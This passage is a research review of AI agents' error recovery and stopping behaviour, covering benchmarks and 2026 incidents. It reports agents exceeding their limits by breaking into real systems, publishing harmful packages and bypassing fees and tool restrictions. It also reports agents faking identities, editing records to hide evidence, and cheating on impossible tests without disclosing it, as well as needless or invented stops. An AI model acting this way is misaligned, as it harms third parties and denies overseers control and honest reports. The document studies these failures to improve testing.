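The trained model recovered from 14.9% of states in Kimi-K3's failed runs, compared with 12.0% for Kimi-K3 itself, even though Kimi-K3 is much stronger when starting a task from the beginning. In one task, the user wanted their usual order from a restaurant, and Kimi-K3 had chosen a meal without checking what the user normally bought. The trained model took over, opened the order history, compared four past orders and found that the recurring item was a Kale Caesar. The trained model's advantage may be partly because Kimi-K3 had to retry tasks it had already failed three times.

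Bu and colleagues also found that recovery examples improved ordinary performance, provided that they resembled the agents' own errors. Replacing a tenth of the 100,000 training examples with recordings of people correcting their mistakes raised OSWorld success from 15.3% to 16.1%, while replacing that tenth with repairs of agents' mistakes raised it to 18.8%. In another series, success peaked at 21.4% when a tenth of the examples involved reflecting on a mistake and fell to 14.8% at three tenths, lower than with none. Some of their trained agents wasted steps looking for problems that didn't exist.

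Lim and colleagues saw a similar trade-off in a small phone model. Training only on states that contained an error raised recovery from 21.5% to 30.8% but slightly lowered clean-start success, from 20.0% to 18.5%. Training on a mixture of error states, the steps just before them and ordinary examples raised recovery to 26.2% and clean-start success to 27.7%. Each test had only 65 cases, so these changes represent between one and six cases.

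An agent that is too quick to suspect errors can seem skilled at recovery in a takeover test, because every run contains an error. When Hu and colleagues left out the checks that kept their practice workflows accurate, the trained model recovered from 13.0% of states, compared with 10.3% for the fully trained version. But it explicitly recognised fewer errors, and it succeeded on 17.2% of clean starts instead of 24.5%. It had learned to go back and redo earlier work indiscriminately, which does damage when there is no error to fix.

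## Incidents in which agents kept going when they should have stopped

In most recovery tests, an agent fails if it stops before finishing the task. During 2026, several agents carried on when they should have stopped, and their actions affected real people and companies. These incidents are observational evidence, and investigators had to work out afterwards why the agents behaved as they did.

The most serious incidents happened in capture-the-flag exercises, a standard cybersecurity test in which the agent has to break into a practice network and retrieve a hidden piece of data, the "flag". The tester wants the agent to attack, but only the practice targets.

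### Seven runs that reached real systems

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents across seven runs of roughly 10 to 34 hours each. The models had internet access, although their prompts said they did not. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributes this to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner. None of the prompts listed the systems the models were allowed to attack.

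Early in one run, Claude Mythos 5 decided to publish a harmful package in a public software repository because it expected its practice target to install the package. It spent most of the run trying to register an account, and took more than 1,300 actions between choosing the plan and publishing the package. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, all probably belonging to security companies that check new software. The model used login details from one of them to enter that company's database. It was preparing another package when the session timed out.

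Claude Opus 4.7 made the same mistake in four runs. After failing to find the flag in its practice target, it came across a real company with nearly the same name. In the run Anthropic studied most closely, this happened after about 1,800 actions. The model recognised that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise, so it downloaded user records and deleted an account.

An unreleased research model lost its target when the test environment shut the target down after 24 hours. The model searched for the target and reached the open internet. It tested whether the internet was real, wrongly concluded that it was a replica, and broke into an unrelated system. About 600 actions after that conclusion, the model recognised the name of a real company, declared the company out of scope and stopped attacking it.

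An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable. It worked out what had happened and tried to end the task, but the command failed because of a fault in the harness. The model tried to give up seven more times. It also kept looking for the flag, entered an outside system and read one person's private information. The run ended when the model used up its token budget.

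### Biased reasoning and recklessness

In July, when it knew of only three of these incidents, Anthropic described them as closer to operational failures. The models kept writing that they were in a simulation, so they seemed to have attacked real systems by mistake. In September, Anthropic said it should not have relied so heavily on what the models wrote and named two failings in the models themselves.

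Recklessness is a dangerous form of persistence, a propensity to keep trying to solve the task even when this could lead to harm. An agent that clicks a dead button forty times is persistent but not reckless, because the clicks harm nobody. Biased reasoning means interpreting evidence selectively, in ways that justify what the model is doing. It can also lead a model to stop too early. Among the Mythos 5 training episodes that Anthropic flagged for milder biased reasoning, 18.6% involved a manufactured excuse to give up.

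To test for biased reasoning, Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the information that the model had received during the incident, one piece at a time. The copies judged that 79% of it probably came from real systems, while the model had clearly read only about 1% of it that way during the run. Some difference is expected, because the fresh copies hadn't seen the prompt that ruled out internet access. But the model's answers also changed during the run. When Anthropic paused the transcript shortly after the model had chosen its plan and asked about real-world effects, the model acknowledged in up to 88% of its answers that there might be some. By action 250, this had fallen to about 15%.

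To test for recklessness, Anthropic edited the transcript and let the model continue from there. When Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan, stronger signs that the target was real raised the share of continuations that mentioned this possibility from about 11% to 88%, but the share that went on acting outside the exercise stayed at about 45%. Only an explicit statement that the system was live on the public internet stopped the model from using its original route, and in 22% of those continuations it looked for a simulated way to carry out the same plan.

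A reminder to stay within the named systems worked well at first but weakened within a few turns. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing it had read, 55% of the time one turn later, and 40% of the time three turns later. Without a reminder, it never stopped. Anthropic calls this a "momentum effect" and saw the same pattern in the other two incidents it studied in depth. Sinha and colleagues found something similar in simple sums, where a history of mistakes made further mistakes more likely. If reminders keep losing their effect at anything like this rate, a rule stated once at the start of a long task may offer little protection.

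The research model stopped by itself, but that may have been luck. When Anthropic replayed up to ten actions from the moment the model recognised the company, it stopped in only 5.5% of cases. If each further ten actions had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, the model would have an even chance of stopping within about 120 actions. If a model that ignores the evidence once tends to keep ignoring it, it might never stop. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

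### Fake identities in a UK government test

AISI left internet access on in its own exercise in July to match a human attacker's conditions. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs by seven models. Agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations, in ten of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that they occurred in nine of the model's 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs, and the remaining five models took none in 44 runs.

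In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted harmful code to a public software project and created fake identities to pressure a maintainer to accept it. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm. Anthropic had found no attempt to hide evidence in the four incidents from its own tests.

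AISI attributes the behaviour partly to the agent's persistence in pursuing a hard goal. Nobody had told the agent not to use the open internet in this way or not to deceive people, because such instructions had not seemed necessary for models with safety training. In some runs, a badly configured prompt also led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the task within the limits it was given. But it behaved the same way in some runs where it had all the instructions it needed to solve the task as intended, so the faulty prompt can't be the whole explanation.

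OpenAI reported a similar incident in which, during a cybersecurity evaluation, its agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The incident led OpenAI to build its propensity test for unauthorized attacks.

### Forms, fees and restrictions on ordinary websites

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes four types of incidents that are closer to the everyday work of a web agent. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it shouldn't have, got around a restriction on data that required a fee or an access token, and evaded the limits of its own tool for fetching web pages. In the last two types, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

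In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a local police department a tip about a homicide. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) quotes the model as writing "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area". The model left the name and contact fields empty.

Anthropic says the known cases had minimal real-world impact and considers them much less severe than the cybersecurity incidents. Some involved federal, state or local government websites, so the company briefed the White House and notified each agency. According to IANS, the White House then directed AI companies to secure their systems.

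The incidents have also changed how companies and governments test agents. Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that Anthropic has cut off live web access in its internal evaluations, which leaves closed copies of websites as the main alternative. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a monitor the company had already introduced, which blocks attempts to leave a test environment, ends the task and alerts a person. AISI is adding tighter network controls, live monitoring and checks that each task has a permitted solution.

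Similar behaviour appeared in the training of Claude Mythos 5. Some practice tasks on simulated websites and desktops were flawed and could not be solved. In these tasks, the model sometimes invented data, guessed passwords or bypassed a login, and justified this by noting that the site was fake. Anthropic found such behaviour in about 0.025% of the model's training episodes, mostly in a subset of computer-use tasks. The model was right about those sites, but a model that learns to treat obstacles this way in training may do the same on a real site that it mistakes for a fake one.

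### Skill, unwillingness to stop and mistaken permission

The agents' skill, their tendency to keep going and their mistaken beliefs about what they were allowed to do contributed to these incidents to different degrees. The table gives the most important factor in each case.

| Case | Main factor | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 and the software repository | Unwillingness to stop, with considerable skill | It overcame repeated registration failures and continued despite strong signs that its target was real |
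| Opus 4.7 and the company with a similar name | Mistaken belief about permission | It knew that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise |
| Research model and the outside system | Mistaken belief about the environment | It thought it was in a replica and stopped after recognising a real company |
| Early Opus 4.6 and the unreachable target | No working way to stop | It tried to end the task eight times |
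| Mythos 5 and the software maintainer | Unwillingness to stop | It turned to deception, in some runs even though it had the instructions for a permitted solution |
| Claude on ordinary websites | Unwillingness to stop in some cases | It worked around fees, access requirements and limits on its tools |

The experiments on Opus 4.7 suggest that its case was about permission. In continuations from the original transcript, the model engaged with the real company's website 69% of the time. Adding a record that showed a long-established business made almost no difference (67%). A notice on the website denying permission reduced the figure to 23%, and most of that was harmless reading of pages. A firm message from the operator reduced it to zero.

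The model had made little effort to check its assumption. When asked whether it had authorization, it answered yes 75% of the time, but when asked who had granted the authorization and whether it covered a real company's systems, it answered every time that its actions were not permitted. Because one follow-up question could correct the mistake, this was different from a refusal to stop, but the agent was still careless to download hundreds of people's records before checking.

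Anthropic also changed the research model's instructions so that it could end a broken task without penalty if it gave a valid reason. The model then gave up every time within four turns of discovering that its target was gone. This suggests that some apparent unwillingness to stop comes from tests that provide no acceptable way to stop. An agent in a capture-the-flag exercise, for example, often has nobody to ask when its target is missing.

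Mythos 5 looks worse on the same kind of evidence. In a few experiments, Anthropic let models continue after a monitor blocked one of their actions. Opus 4.7 generally stopped attacking the real company, while Mythos 5 often tried a similar action and was blocked again. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) also reports that the model often attacked in simulations even where it said, when asked directly, that doing so would harm real people. A mistaken belief that nobody would get hurt doesn't explain those attacks.

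A training decision may partly explain this. Anthropic had built practice tasks with a legitimate blocker, in which the model earned a reward only by accepting failure and leaving the blocker alone. It trained one version of Mythos 5 with early forms of these tasks, and another without them but with a penalty for asking unnecessary questions. Anthropic released the second version, largely because its employees found it much more usable. The company now says that removing the tasks was a mistake and probably contributed to the model's unusual misalignment. Users dislike agents that give up or ask too many questions, so other developers will be tempted to make the same choice.

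### How much the incidents can show about ordinary use

The incidents show that agents can keep going for many hours after they should have stopped, but not how often they do this in ordinary use. In the cybersecurity tests, the testers had told the agents to attack something and had switched off the usual safeguards. Anthropic thinks the behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, and found that the filters on its released Claude Fable 5 would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. The October cases show that milder versions can occur without an instruction to attack, but they don't show how often either.

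Investigators found most of these cases by searching for problems. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed the Opus 4.6 incident. The company later searched 481 million transcripts, used Claude to review the 9.2 million that showed possible signs of internet access, and found no further case as severe. A rate of seven runs in 481 million, or about one in 69 million, is nearly meaningless because about 98% of the transcripts showed no sign of internet access, so those agents probably never had the opportunity. A useful rate would cover only runs in which an agent was stuck and could reach outside systems, including those in which the agent stopped.

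AISI's figure of 21% (9 in 43) has a clearer denominator, but it comes from one unusual exercise. The runs were also not independent, because one agent left public messages with instructions that later agents found and used. The 21% is therefore not a precise estimate even for that exercise, let alone for an agent booking appointments.

The explanations are less certain than the events. Anthropic changed its account of the first three incidents within six weeks, and it relied on language models to classify far more material than its staff could check. The company had also trained the models it was investigating. METR has agreed to investigate independently, with access to the transcripts and Anthropic's staff, which should help.

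The incidents may not reflect how the newest models behave. Newer Claude models did better in later simulations, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the improvement comes from better training or from awareness of being tested. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks at a higher rate than its OpenAI predecessors.

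### Why incidents and benchmarks seem to disagree

Mythos 5 kept working through failed registrations for more than a thousand actions until it succeeded. Yet in Hu and colleagues' takeover tests, even the best models recovered from fewer than a quarter of their own failed runs, and from none after 25 steps. Differences in model capability can explain only part of this difference, because Opus 4.6 and 4.7, which were involved in two of the four incidents that Anthropic assessed in September, are older than the Opus 4.8 that Hu and colleagues tested.

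The number of actions an agent can take makes a big difference, because with enough of them it can keep trying approaches that rarely work until one succeeds. Hu and colleagues gave each model one attempt per failed state, and many desktop tests end after 100 steps or fewer. The incident runs Anthropic describes lasted about 1,300 to 2,100 actions. For most of that time, nobody who might have stopped the agent was watching.

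The agents in the incidents also worked largely through text-based tools, where a command usually returns a written result and the agent doesn't have to work out where to click. Using a screen adds a source of failure that has little to do with recovery. In Bu and colleagues' desktop tests, GPT 5.1 recovered far more often when a small model helped it click in the right place.

The obstacles were different too. An agent can tell at once that a registration has been rejected, whereas the takeover tests start from mistakes that the agent has overlooked. An agent that handles rejections very well can still be very bad at finding its own mistakes.

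An agent can also have a low success rate on a task and still do serious damage while attempting it. None of the four runs that Anthropic describes in detail appears to have ended with the agent completing its exercise, so a benchmark would record all four as failures. Those scores would not reflect that the agents broke into real systems along the way.

The incidents provide some support for the low recovery rates, because the agents made hidden mistakes and corrected them slowly or not at all. Opus 4.7 attacked the wrong company for about 150 actions and still hadn't corrected its mistake when it lost access. This resembles working on the wrong file, an error from which the agents in Bu and colleagues' tests rarely recovered. The research model took about 600 actions to discover that its "replica" of the internet was real. These agents might have done less harm if they had been better at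 noticing such mistakes, but more skill at getting past rejections would probably have led to more harm.

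## Tests of whether agents stop when a task has no permitted solution

A stop test blocks every permitted route to the goal, so the agent should stop and tell the user why. In a recovery test, stopping is a failure because a permitted route always remains.

The same behaviour can be right in one test and wrong in the other. Suppose a motor-vehicle office takes bookings on its main website and on an older mobile site. If the main site is down, an agent that switches to the mobile site has recovered well. But if the main site rejects the booking because the user has to pay an overdue fine first, and the mobile site doesn't check for fines, an agent that switches is getting around a rule, although its clicks may look the same.

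A test of whether agents stop also needs to give them a working way to do so. Without one, an agent can appear more persistent than it is, like an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 whose command to end the task kept failing.

### Desktop tasks that an agent should question

OSWorld includes a few infeasible tasks, such as requests for a feature the program doesn't have. The agent passes if it ends the run by returning FAIL. It doesn't have to give a reason, so an agent that recognized the task was infeasible scores the same as one that gave up because it couldn't find the right menu.

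*Just Do It!?* (Shayegani, Hines and colleagues, 2026) introduces BLIND-ACT, a set of 90 desktop tasks built with OSWorld's software. The tasks test for blind goal-directedness, the paper's term for pursuing a goal regardless of whether it is feasible, safe or sensible in context. They cover three patterns, with 30 tasks for each. The table shows how often nine models set out to do the wrong thing and how often they fully carried it out.

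| Pattern | Example | Set out to do it | Carried it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignoring the context | Posting the contents of a file as a comment, although the file contains a death threat | 81.1% | 52.5% |
| Guessing when a request is ambiguous | Running one of two scripts without reading it, which deletes the user's files | 74.0% | 42.6% |
| Pursuing a contradictory or impossible goal | Trying to reserve 20,000 GB on a 54 GB disk | 87.4% | 28.9% |
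| All tasks | | 80.8% | 41.3% |

In the disk example, some agents failed in the graphical tool and then tried powerful commands in a terminal. The commands sometimes damaged the disk so badly that the machine could no longer start. Many recovery tests reward trying another tool after the first one fails.

BLIND-ACT accepts other behaviours as safe besides refusing. If a user asks for the air conditioning to be set to 160°F, the agent may choose a sensible temperature instead. If a user asks it to share code that contains secret keys, it may remove the keys and share the rest. Many of the tasks therefore test whether an agent does a job carefully, and the third pattern comes closest to testing only whether it stops.

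OpenAI's o4-mini scored the runs as an automated judge. Its verdicts matched those of human reviewers in 93.75% of a sample of 48 runs, all by GPT-4.1. On whether the agent had pursued a goal blindly, the judge and reviewers agreed on every run for the first two patterns but on only 81% for impossible goals, where the judge flagged 10 of 16 runs and the reviewers flagged 7. They disagreed about agents that began an impossible task and stopped once they noticed the problem, for example after opening an image that the user wanted cropped to a negative size. The reviewers usually accepted this as a correct stop. If only 7 in 10 flags were right for the other models too, the 87.4% in the table would fall to about 61%, though 16 runs are too few for a reliable correction.

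Shayegani and colleagues examined 213 runs in which GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 or o4-mini pursued a goal blindly, and found that the agent had recognised the harm or contradiction in only 27. Prompting agents to pause and reflect before each step lowered the average rate of blind pursuit from 80.8% to 61.4%. The rate for Claude Opus 4 fell further, from 63.3% to 21.1%.

These rates don't measure how often agents behave this way in everyday use, because Shayegani and colleagues kept only tasks that reliably provoked the behaviour. The newest of the nine models was GPT-5, released in August 2025, and the evidence on later models comes from coding and cybersecurity.

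### Coding tasks with impossible tests

A test of whether agents stop doesn't need a judge if the only way to pass is to break the instructions. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) meets this condition by altering the automated tests that check the agent's program in existing coding tasks. In one task, the correct answer for a certain input is 2, but the altered test accepts only 3. The researchers told agents to follow the written description, and to stop and explain if a test contradicted it. Any program that passes has violated the description, so the pass rate measures how often agents cheat.

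GPT-5 cheated on 76% of bug-fixing tasks from real software projects when one expected value in the tests was wrong, and on 54% when two tests contradicted each other. It cheated on only 2.9% of short programming puzzles with one wrong value. Some agents edited the tests, which the instructions forbade. Others wrote a special case for the tested input, or redefined "equals" so that every comparison returned true.

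The harness strongly affected these rates. It normally returned each failed program with feedback and prompted the agent to try again, up to ten attempts in total. Compared with a single attempt, this raised honest success on the original bug-fixing tasks from 80% to 83%, but it also raised cheating on the contradictory versions from 33% to 38%. Zhong and colleagues then let agents end the run by submitting a phrase requesting human help. Cheating on the contradictory tasks fell from 54% to 9% for GPT-5 and from 49% to 12% for OpenAI's o3, with a fairly small loss on solvable tasks. Claude Opus 4.1 improved much less. The harness's repeated prompts to continue seem to explain much of the two OpenAI models' apparent tendency to keep going.

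ImpossibleBench counts every failed run as honest, whether the agent explained the contradiction, ran out of attempts, or tried unsuccessfully to cheat. Its cheating rate therefore understates how often agents try to cheat.

In *Truthgate*, Ghosh (2026) gave the altered puzzles to newer models. Claude Sonnet 5.5 cheated on 21.7% of them, compared with 2.8% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 1.7% for Claude Haiku 5.5. Ghosh used a different harness, so these rates aren't directly comparable with GPT-5's.

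Agents can cheat without a long series of failures first. Of the 55 cheats that Ghosh analysed, 16 came before the agent had run any tests, and the number of earlier failed test runs didn't predict which agents would cheat. The agents also rarely reported their cheating unprompted. Sonnet and Opus mentioned none of their 52 cheats, so a user who received only the finished program would have seen a passing test and no warning. When asked for a final report, all 55 agents admitted cheating.

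### Rebuilt versions of the 2026 incidents

After the incidents in which its models attacked real systems, Anthropic built simulated tasks with similar conditions. One is a capture-the-flag exercise whose only solution lies outside the systems the agent is allowed to attack. Others come from ordinary software and data work, and the agent can't complete them without probing or breaking the boundary of its sandbox.

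The table shows how often each model took at least one severely harmful action in the exercise, such as faking an identity, planting harmful code or breaking into an outside system. It also shows how often each model tried to leave the sandbox in the other tasks.

| Model | Severely harmful action in the exercise | Attempt to leave the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
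| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did much better than Mythos 5 in the exercise, but no better than the older Opus 4.6 and 4.7. A model's result on one kind of task also didn't reliably predict its result on the other. For example, Mythos 5.1 never tried to leave the sandbox, but it took a severely harmful action in a third of the exercises. A single stop test could therefore be misleading.

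The absolute rates are probably higher than they would be in real use, because another AI model simulated the environment and tried to draw out bad behaviour. Anthropic doesn't know how often agents meet such conditions in practice.

It is also unclear what the harmful actions show about the newer models. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took them only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated. Mythos 5 treated the whole environment as simulated in 76% of its harmful runs. In the other 24%, it accepted that the systems were real but decided that the people it dealt with were bots or actors.

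One explanation is that the simulation was unconvincing and the newer models would have held back on a real network. Another is that an impossible task pushes a model towards whatever conclusion lets it continue. The first explanation is hard to rely on, because Mythos 5 also said its targets were simulated when they were real. Järviniemi and colleagues at AISI therefore advise testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model has said the setting is fake.

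### Telling the model that its target is real

Järviniemi and colleagues tested whether better information would have stopped Mythos 5 in the July incident, when it attacked a public software project. They took the model's history up to just before it submitted its harmful code and replaced it with a summary of its work so far, as harnesses often do in long tasks. They added up to 16 statements to the summary, indicating that the project's maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test and that the model was on the real internet. The model then continued for up to 50 turns with simulated tools, so it could not harm anyone.

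Mythos 5 continued the attack in every run, even with all 16 statements present. Yet when the researchers asked it directly, it said more than half the time that the attack was harmful and out of scope once about four statements were present. Most of the other models also often continued attacks that they described as harmful when asked. Only Claude Opus 5.5 never did, though it also showed more awareness that it might be in a test.

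A direct prohibition worked much better than evidence. When the summary also contained a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", Mythos 5 continued in only 3 of 25 runs. A fresh reminder of its limits had also worked well in Anthropic's own experiments. But an operator can't write a prohibition for every case, so an agent also has to draw the right conclusion from what it finds.

The replays begin after the model has chosen its plan, so they show only how hard it is to stop. A second test by Järviniemi and colleagues measures how often models start such a plan, using 100 simulated security exercises. Each exercise names a permitted target and begins with a summary of failed attempts to solve the challenge. Mythos 5 tried to deliver harmful code to an outside party in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Claude Opus 4.8 in 8% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%. The rate was 1% for Claude Opus 5, 0.3% for Mythos 5.1,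 and zero for Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5.

The AISI figures for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 are far below the 31% and 33% that Anthropic measured in its rebuilt exercise. Part of the reason is probably that Anthropic counted any severely harmful action, including a fake identity, while AISI counted only attempts to deliver harmful code. The two groups also used different scenarios.

### Stopping too early

An agent that gives up on every task would get a perfect score on impossible ones, so a test of whether agents stop must also include similar tasks that they can complete. Zhong et al. and Ghosh both did this by running the original coding tasks as well.

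Agents can give up on solvable tasks, as GPT-4o often did when Kara and colleagues broke its network connection. Anthropic found a less honest form of this while training Mythos 5, in which the model sometimes called a task infeasible, doubted that conclusion, and still declared the task impossible.

Needless stops can annoy users even when an agent makes few of them. Suppose one task in 20 is impossible, and an agent stops on 90% of the impossible tasks and 5% of the others. Out of 1,000 tasks, it stops correctly on 45 and needlessly on about 48. More than half of its stops are mistakes because solvable tasks are much more common. A developer who hears mainly about the needless stops may train the agent to stop less often, which will probably eliminate some of the useful stops too.

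An agent can get better at stopping on impossible tasks without giving up more often on solvable ones. Ghosh added one sentence telling Sonnet 5.5 not to write special cases for tests. Its cheats on 60 impossible tasks fell from 22 to 1, and it still solved the original tasks about as often as before.

Training may be able to do the same. Anthropic left some practice tasks out of Mythos 5's training. It had feared that these tasks made the model lazy, but after further experiments it no longer thinks they were a major cause. A version trained on more tasks of this kind averaged 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, compared with 4.1 for the released model.

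### Restraint or inability

An agent may stay within its limits because it chooses to or because it can't get past them. The chance that it crosses a limit is

$$P(\text{crosses}) = P(\text{tries}) \times P(\text{succeeds} \mid \text{tries}),$$

and a low result can come from either factor. In BLIND-ACT, GPT-4.1 and the small model Qwen2.5-7B both set out to do the wrong thing in 84.4% of tasks. GPT-4.1 carried it out in 54.1% and Qwen2.5-7B in only 21.1%. A test that recorded only completed actions would make the smaller model look much safer, although it was just as willing. With more skill, it could become as harmful as GPT-4.1 without any change in what it tries to do.

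The AISI exercises suggest that this also matters for far stronger models. When GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 didn't complete an attack, their written reasoning mainly cited a practical barrier, such as failing to create an account. The other five models mostly wrote that the attack would be harmful or out of scope. GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both had a rate of zero, but only Opus 5.5 seems to have shown restraint. Opus 4.8 also often ran out of context, so its 8% rate might have been higher in longer runs. These comparisons are only indicative, because a model's written reasons may not be its real ones.

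A tester can reduce the problem by making the forbidden route easy. Anthropic did this in a simplified version of the attack on Hugging Face, where the task had no honest solution but the security flaws were easy to exploit. None of the eight Claude models in the table above attacked the simulated company. A version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained to cheat attacked it in 38% of runs. Since that version could carry out the attack, the ordinary Opus 4.8 probably held back for a reason other than lack of skill.

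## Whether to track recovery and persistence separately

Safety researchers have treated the ability to get past obstacles as part of dangerous autonomy since at least 2023. They have usually included it in a broader score. Whether it should have a separate score depends partly on what the existing scores already measure.

### From a list of obstacles to a single number

In 2023, a researcher at ARC Evals, the group that later became METR, proposed a threshold for "autonomous replication and adaptation". An AI system would cross it if it could earn money, rent computers, install working copies of itself on them and plausibly survive some opposition. To adapt in this sense, the system would have to keep going when a website closed, a cloud provider blocked its browser tool, or CAPTCHAs changed, which is much more than coping with a new page layout.

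Nobody can safely test all of that directly, so the proposal broke it into smaller tasks. The easier tasks involved simple obstacles, such as finding a bug in the agent's own browsing tool or repairing a software installation with conflicting packages. The harder ones included training a small image-recognition model, which could help an agent with a task it couldn't otherwise do. A developer could then ensure that none of its models passed, say, half of the harder tasks. Passing all the easier tasks would be weak evidence, because they didn't test whether a system could adapt to the larger obstacles it would meet outside the tests.

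METR's 2024 protocol for testing autonomy sorted tasks by length instead. Level 0 covers tasks that take a person one to four minutes, and each of the six higher levels covers tasks four times as long as the one before. Adding up the agent's average success rate at every level gives a total $L$, which converts to a time horizon in hours:

$$H = \frac{4^L}{60}.$$

Suppose an agent completes every task at level 0, then 94%, 80%, 50% and 10% at the next four levels, and none after that. Its total is 3.34 and its horizon is 1.7 hours. Recovery affects the horizon because longer tasks give an agent more chances to go wrong, but the horizon alone doesn't show how much recovery contributed. METR asked testers to read the transcripts of failed runs, mainly to rule out broken tasks and software. It also hoped to develop separate scores for different risk-related skills.

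METR considered a time horizon below one hour good evidence that a model posed little risk of catastrophe through autonomous action. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached about an hour in 2025 on a later, somewhat different METR measure. Testers can therefore no longer rely on a low score to show that leading models pose little risk, and they need to know more about what still limits these models.

Similarly, Anthropic reported in October 2024 that it had replaced the placeholder tasks in its autonomy evaluation with a stronger test of whether a model could do work that takes an expert two to eight hours.

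RepliBench (Black and colleagues, 2025) went back to testing the parts of replication separately. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) compares it with a study by Pan and colleagues that tested fewer but more integrated scenarios. Pan and colleagues found evidence that models could replicate, while the models tested in RepliBench fell short of replicating. Neither study showed a model replicating through a realistic series of obstacles, where it would have to acquire resources, avoid detection and obtain more computing power.

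Separate tests of each step can't distinguish agents that recover from failures from agents that don't. Suppose replication takes 20 steps and three agents each pass a separate test of every step 90% of the time. An agent that can't repair any failures would complete the whole chain 12% of the time, compared with 36% for one that repairs half of its failures and 67% for one that repairs 80% of them.

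### Where recovery appears in current safety frameworks

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July sets four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns automated research, and one concerns misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings. None mentions recovery or persistence. The last comes closest, because it covers systems with a "moderate capacity for autonomous, goal-directed operation and subterfuge", and an agent that couldn't recover from its mistakes would struggle to operate this way for long.

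Anthropic doesn't commit to a fixed list of tests for these thresholds. It recommends that developers make a strong argument for safety, and expects that for misaligned systems this argument may at first rely heavily on what the models can't do. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) opens its case on misalignment by claiming that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities.

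OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* separates "tracked" categories of capability from "research" categories. *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, lists long-range autonomy and autonomous replication as research categories. OpenAI thought these capabilities could lead to severe harm but was still working out how that might happen and how to test for them. It didn't list recovery as a research focus area, although long-range autonomy would presumably require it.

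Developers that follow the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI must assess four systemic risks, and Uuk and colleagues note that loss of control is among them. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* defines loss of control as risks from being unable to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The definition includes a model evading the controls of its developer or user, and autonomous conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. Unauthorised computer access isn't on that list of crimes, so unless something was stolen, an attack like the one OpenAI's agents made on Hugging Face would have to count as an evasion of controls to meet the definition.

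### What the 2026 safety report said about obstacles

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, includes a table of capabilities relevant to loss of control. The first is acting autonomously, which includes achieving goals "in spite of obstacles". According to the report, agents had not reached that point. They reliably failed on longer tasks, lost track of their progress and often could not "adapt to unexpected obstacles".

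That assessment now looks too low for obstacles that an agent can see. During one of the year's incidents, Claude Mythos 5 got past a long series of failed registrations on a real website. The assessment has held up better for mistakes the agent hasn't noticed. Even the best models in the takeover tests recovered from fewer than a quarter of their own failed states, though those tests didn't include the newest models.

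Anyone who tracks recovery therefore has to say which kind, because an average of the two would have hidden the ability that made the incident possible.

### How closely recovery follows general skill

If better agents always recover better, a separate recovery score is redundant. The main evidence that they do comes from Hu and colleagues, who found a rank correlation of 0.89 between clean-start success and recovery across six models. The table shows the underlying figures.

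| Model | Clean-start success | Noticed the error | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.5 | 85.0% | 37.7% | 21.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 68.9% | 33.1% | 23.7% |
| Kimi-K3 | 66.9% | 30.9% | 12.0% |
| EvoCUA-32B | 18.1% | 28.1% | 4.6% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 9.2% | 19.8% | 0.35% |
| OpenCUA-72B | 5.1% | 20.2% | 0.44% |

The six models fall into two groups of three, far apart on both measures, and the gap between the groups alone produces most of the correlation. If the order within each group were random, the rank correlation would still average 0.77, and it would reach 0.89 or more a quarter of the time. The correlation is therefore weak evidence about whether two strong models with similar clean-start scores will recover equally well, which a developer comparing new models would want to know.

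Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi-K3 have clean-start scores two points apart, but Opus recovered about twice as often. This difference could be due to chance, because many of the takeover states come from the same failed runs and the two models faced different errors.

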